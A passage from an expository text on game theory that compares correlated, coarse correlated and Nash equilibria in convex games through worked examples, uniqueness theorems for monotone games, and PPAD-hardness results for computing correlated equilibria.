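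The gap can be much larger. Suppose two players each choose a side, left or right, and whether to share or grab. If both share on the same side, each earns 2. If one grabs where the other shares, the grabber earns 3 and the other nothing. In all other cases both earn nothing. This finite game, with four options per player, becomes a convex game when players can use mixed strategies. The coordinator tosses a coin and recommends that both share on the left or both share on the right, and each earns 2 by following. A player who commits in advance to grabbing on one side meets the other player there half the time and earns 1.5 on average, and no other fixed strategy does better. In costs, the regret is −2 − (−1.5) = −0.5. But a player who waits for the recommendation and then grabs on that side earns 3, a gain of 1.

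The example also contradicts the claim of Fang and colleagues that correlated regret is never negative. Negative regrets cause trouble because the coordinator minimises only the average regret. Let two players choose numbers from [0, 1], with costs f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 2(x₂ − x₁)², and let the basis be (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the coordinator draws (1, 1) with probability w, player 1's regret is w and player 2's is −2w(1 − w). Their average is smallest at w = 1/4, where player 1 has a regret of 1/4 and would choose 0 instead. Setting w = 0 would be better, because (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium.

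Minimising the largest regret instead of the average would easily fix this second problem. Each regret is convex in the weights, because it is a linear function of them minus a minimum of linear functions, so the largest regret is convex too. The coordinator would then find the best approximate coarse correlated equilibrium that its basis allows.

Finding a full correlated equilibrium requires a different basis as well as a different regret. For the regret, the coordinator could ask each player how much it would save by reacting to each recommendation separately. The basis matters because, if no player's action appears in two of the basis joint actions, each player can infer everyone else's actions from its own recommendation. A player then follows the recommendation only if it is a best response to those actions, so the distribution is a correlated equilibrium only if every joint action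 it uses is a Nash equilibrium. To allow other correlated equilibria, the basis must combine the same few actions of each player in several ways.

### Games in which the gap closes

In two-player zero-sum games, convexity recovers a Nash equilibrium from any coarse correlated equilibrium. Let player 1's cost be φ(x₁, x₂), convex in x₁ and concave in x₂, and let player 2's cost be −φ. Suppose μ is a coarse correlated equilibrium with average actions x̄₁ and x̄₂. For all y₁ and y₂,

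E[φ(x₁, x₂)] ≤ E[φ(y₁, x₂)] ≤ φ(y₁, x̄₂)

E[φ(x₁, x₂)] ≥ E[φ(x₁, y₂)] ≥ φ(x̄₁, y₂)

In each line, the first inequality holds because the player does not gain by switching to a fixed action, and the second is Jensen's inequality. Together the lines give φ(x̄₁, y₂) ≤ φ(y₁, x̄₂) for all y₁ and y₂. Setting y₁ = x̄₁ shows that player 2 cannot gain by leaving (x̄₁, x̄₂), and setting y₂ = x̄₂ shows the same for player 1, so the averages form a Nash equilibrium.

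The distribution itself need not be a correlated equilibrium. In the spiralling game, where f₁ = x₁x₂ and f₂ = −x₁x₂ on [−1, 1], let the coordinator draw (1, 1/2), (−1/2, 1), (−1, −1/2) or (1/2, −1) with equal probability. The average is (0, 0), the Nash equilibrium, and neither player can lower its expected cost by switching to a fixed action. But when player 1 is told to play 1, it knows that x₂ = 1/2 and can lower its cost from 1/2 to −1/2 by playing −1 instead. In games that are not zero-sum, even the average may not be a Nash equilibrium, as with the coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

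Monotonicity gives a stronger result for full correlated equilibrium. Ui (2007), in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, proves that a strictly monotone game with compact action sets and smooth costs has exactly one correlated equilibrium, which always recommends the unique Nash equilibrium x*. For any other joint action x, strict monotonicity gives

F(x)·(x − x*) > F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0

where F is the pseudo-gradient. If a distribution ever recommends something other than x*, the average of F(x)·(x − x*) is positive, and so is at least one player's part of it. That player can lower its average cost by always moving a small fraction of the way from its recommendation towards xᵢ*. The chemical firms did this when they moved halfway towards 4.

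The deviation in this proof is a linear rule, so a strictly monotone game has no other linear correlated equilibrium either. The theorem also holds with Rosen's weights on the players, and even with positive weights that depend on a player's own action. It extends a result for potential games from Abraham Neyman's *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997). Neyman's result, stated for costs, is that if a game has a smooth convex potential and bounded costs, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of joint actions that minimise the potential.

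By Harks's condition for routing games, BPR travel times of degree 4 make the game strictly monotone for up to five players, provided that all players face the same link times. Dividing each player's cost by a constant only changes that cost's weight. Ui's theorem then implies that the Sioux Falls games with two and four players each have a single correlated equilibrium, which recommends the Nash equilibrium every time. A mixture of widely spaced joint actions cannot be a correlated equilibrium of these games, however small the reported regrets, because those regrets measure how close the mixture is to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

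Strict monotonicity does not make the coarse correlated equilibrium unique. In the quadratic family with costs ½xᵢ² + a·x₁x₂ − xᵢ and a between 0 and 1, the Nash equilibrium is x₁ = x₂ = 1/(1 + a). Write d₁ and d₂ for the distances of the recommended actions from it. Together, the players would save on average

E[½d₁² + ½d₂² + 2a·d₁d₂]

if each, acting alone, committed to its Nash action. For a < 1/2 this is positive unless d₁ and d₂ are always zero, so at least one player would deviate from any other distribution. For larger a, the coordinator can move the players by equal amounts s in opposite directions, with a coin toss to decide who goes up. Each player's regret is then s²(1/2 − a), which is not positive.

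| a | Correlated equilibria | Coarse correlated equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just below 1/2 | Only the Nash equilibrium | Only the Nash equilibrium |
| 1/2 to just below 1 | Only the Nash equilibrium | Infinitely many |
| 1 | All mixtures of pairs with x₁ + x₂ = 1 | These and others |
| 2 | Include the coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Include the coin toss |

The chemical firms and the two-link routing game correspond to a = 1/2, the smallest value at which the gap appears. At a = 3/4, a coordinator can lower each player's cost from about −0.163 at the Nash equilibrium to about −0.209, but only if the players commit to following their recommendations before seeing them.

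### What an algorithm can find

In a finite game, the correlated equilibria are the solutions of a linear program with one variable for each joint action. The number of variables grows exponentially with the number of players, but an algorithm that Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden published in 2008 avoids writing them all down. The algorithm relies on each player having a short list of options, which players don't have in poker, in a routing game with a million paths, or in a game where they choose from a continuum.

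Daskalakis and colleagues show that linear correlated equilibria remain computable in polynomial time in multilinear games on any convex action sets. Their algorithm needs only a procedure that checks whether a point belongs to a player's set and, if not, finds a hyperplane separating it from the set. No efficient procedure can decide, in general, whether a given linear rule maps the set into itself, so the algorithm instead looks for a fixed point of the rule, which is easy to compute. If the fixed point lies in the action set, the player can use it, even if the rule would send other actions outside. If no fixed point lies in the set, the algorithm can construct a hyperplane separating the rule from all valid ones, and it continues searching on the side that contains the valid rules.

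Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that this method also works for curved convex costs, because it uses true fixed points. A true fixed point can be hard to find when the rule φ is nonlinear, but the player can randomise instead. It starts at any action, applies φ repeatedly to get a list of T actions, and plays one of them at random. Applying φ to every action in the list shifts the list by one place, so the average cost changes by at most the largest possible difference between two costs, divided by T. A list of length proportional to 1/ε is therefore enough for an error of ε.

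For sets of rules with a moderate number of parameters, such as low-degree polynomials, this gives a method that runs in time polynomial in 1/ε for all convex costs. If ε must be exponentially small, the problem becomes as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction, a map that brings any two points closer together. Anagnostides and colleagues avoid this difficulty when the costs are quadratic.

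For full correlated equilibrium, methods from 2024 need a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, so they run in polynomial time only if ε is a fixed constant. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that much smaller errors are hard to reach, even with two players who each choose d numbers from [0, 1] and have costs quadratic in their own action. For every constant C there is a constant c such that it is PPAD-hard to find a distribution over at most d^C joint actions from which no player can gain more than 1/d^c by deviating. So finding such a distribution is as hard as computing an approximate Nash equilibrium of a general game.

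The proof uses an imitation game like the one in the hardness proof for Nash equilibria. Player 1 has cost |x − y|² and player 2 has cost |y − g(x)|², for some map g. In a correlated equilibrium, player 1's recommendation x must be the average of y given x, and player 2's recommendation y must be the average of g(x) given y. Every recommended x is therefore an average of values of g at recommended points. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* calls a finite set with this property a fixed set. A fixed point is a fixed set with one element, and a cycle is also a fixed set.

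A fixed set need not contain a fixed point or come close to one, so the proof slows the map down by replacing g(x) with (1 − α)x + αg(x) for a small α. A cycle of k points then moves at most α per step, up to a scale factor, so its points lie close together. The displacements g(x) − x add up to zero around the cycle, and they are almost equal because the points are close. Each displacement is therefore almost zero, so every point of the cycle is nearly a fixed point of g. For general fixed sets, the proof needs several values of α at once, with the same averaging weights for all of them.

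The theorem includes a limit on the number of joint actions, but under randomised reductions it extends to much larger distributions that can be sampled efficiently. Some such limit is necessary, at least for fixed sets, because iterating the map gives an approximate fixed set with about 1/ε points. With the same limit, any algorithm that can only query the players' costs needs a number of queries exponential in d/log d, whether or not PPAD problems are hard. Separately, no online method can guarantee a player average regret of 1/poly(d) against all rules, whatever the opponents do, without exponentially many rounds in d.

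For multilinear games on polytopes with a constant number of players, the problem is PPAD-hard if the error must be exponentially small. If the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds, the problem is also PPAD-hard for an error of one over a polynomial. The conjecture is that certain circuit problems stay PPAD-hard even when a solution may violate a small constant fraction of the gates (*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models*, 2026). According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), an OpenAI preprint reports a proof of the conjecture in a stronger form, with an almost linear reduction. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* still states the inverse-polynomial result as conditional on the conjecture, until human experts have verified that proof.

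| Rules a player may use | Multilinear costs | Curved convex costs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Linear | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Polynomials of low degree | Polynomial time | Polynomial in 1/ε; as hard as contraction fixed points for exponentially small ε |
| All | PPAD-hard on polytopes, with limited support | PPAD-hard, with limited support |

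If a game with smooth costs is strictly monotone with a margin that isn't too small, its only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, and the extragradient method finds it efficiently. So none of the hard games with smooth costs can be monotone in this way unless PPAD problems are easy.

Tree games such as poker are multilinear games on special polytopes, and the hardness proof for general polytopes does not cover them. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn et al., 2026) shows that finding a correlated equilibrium of a tree game with perfect recall is in PPAD for any number of players. The equilibrium it constructs is a distribution over at most quadratically many joint plans in the size of the game. Finding one that small is PPAD-hard even with two players, but a polynomial-time algorithm that uses more plans may still exist.
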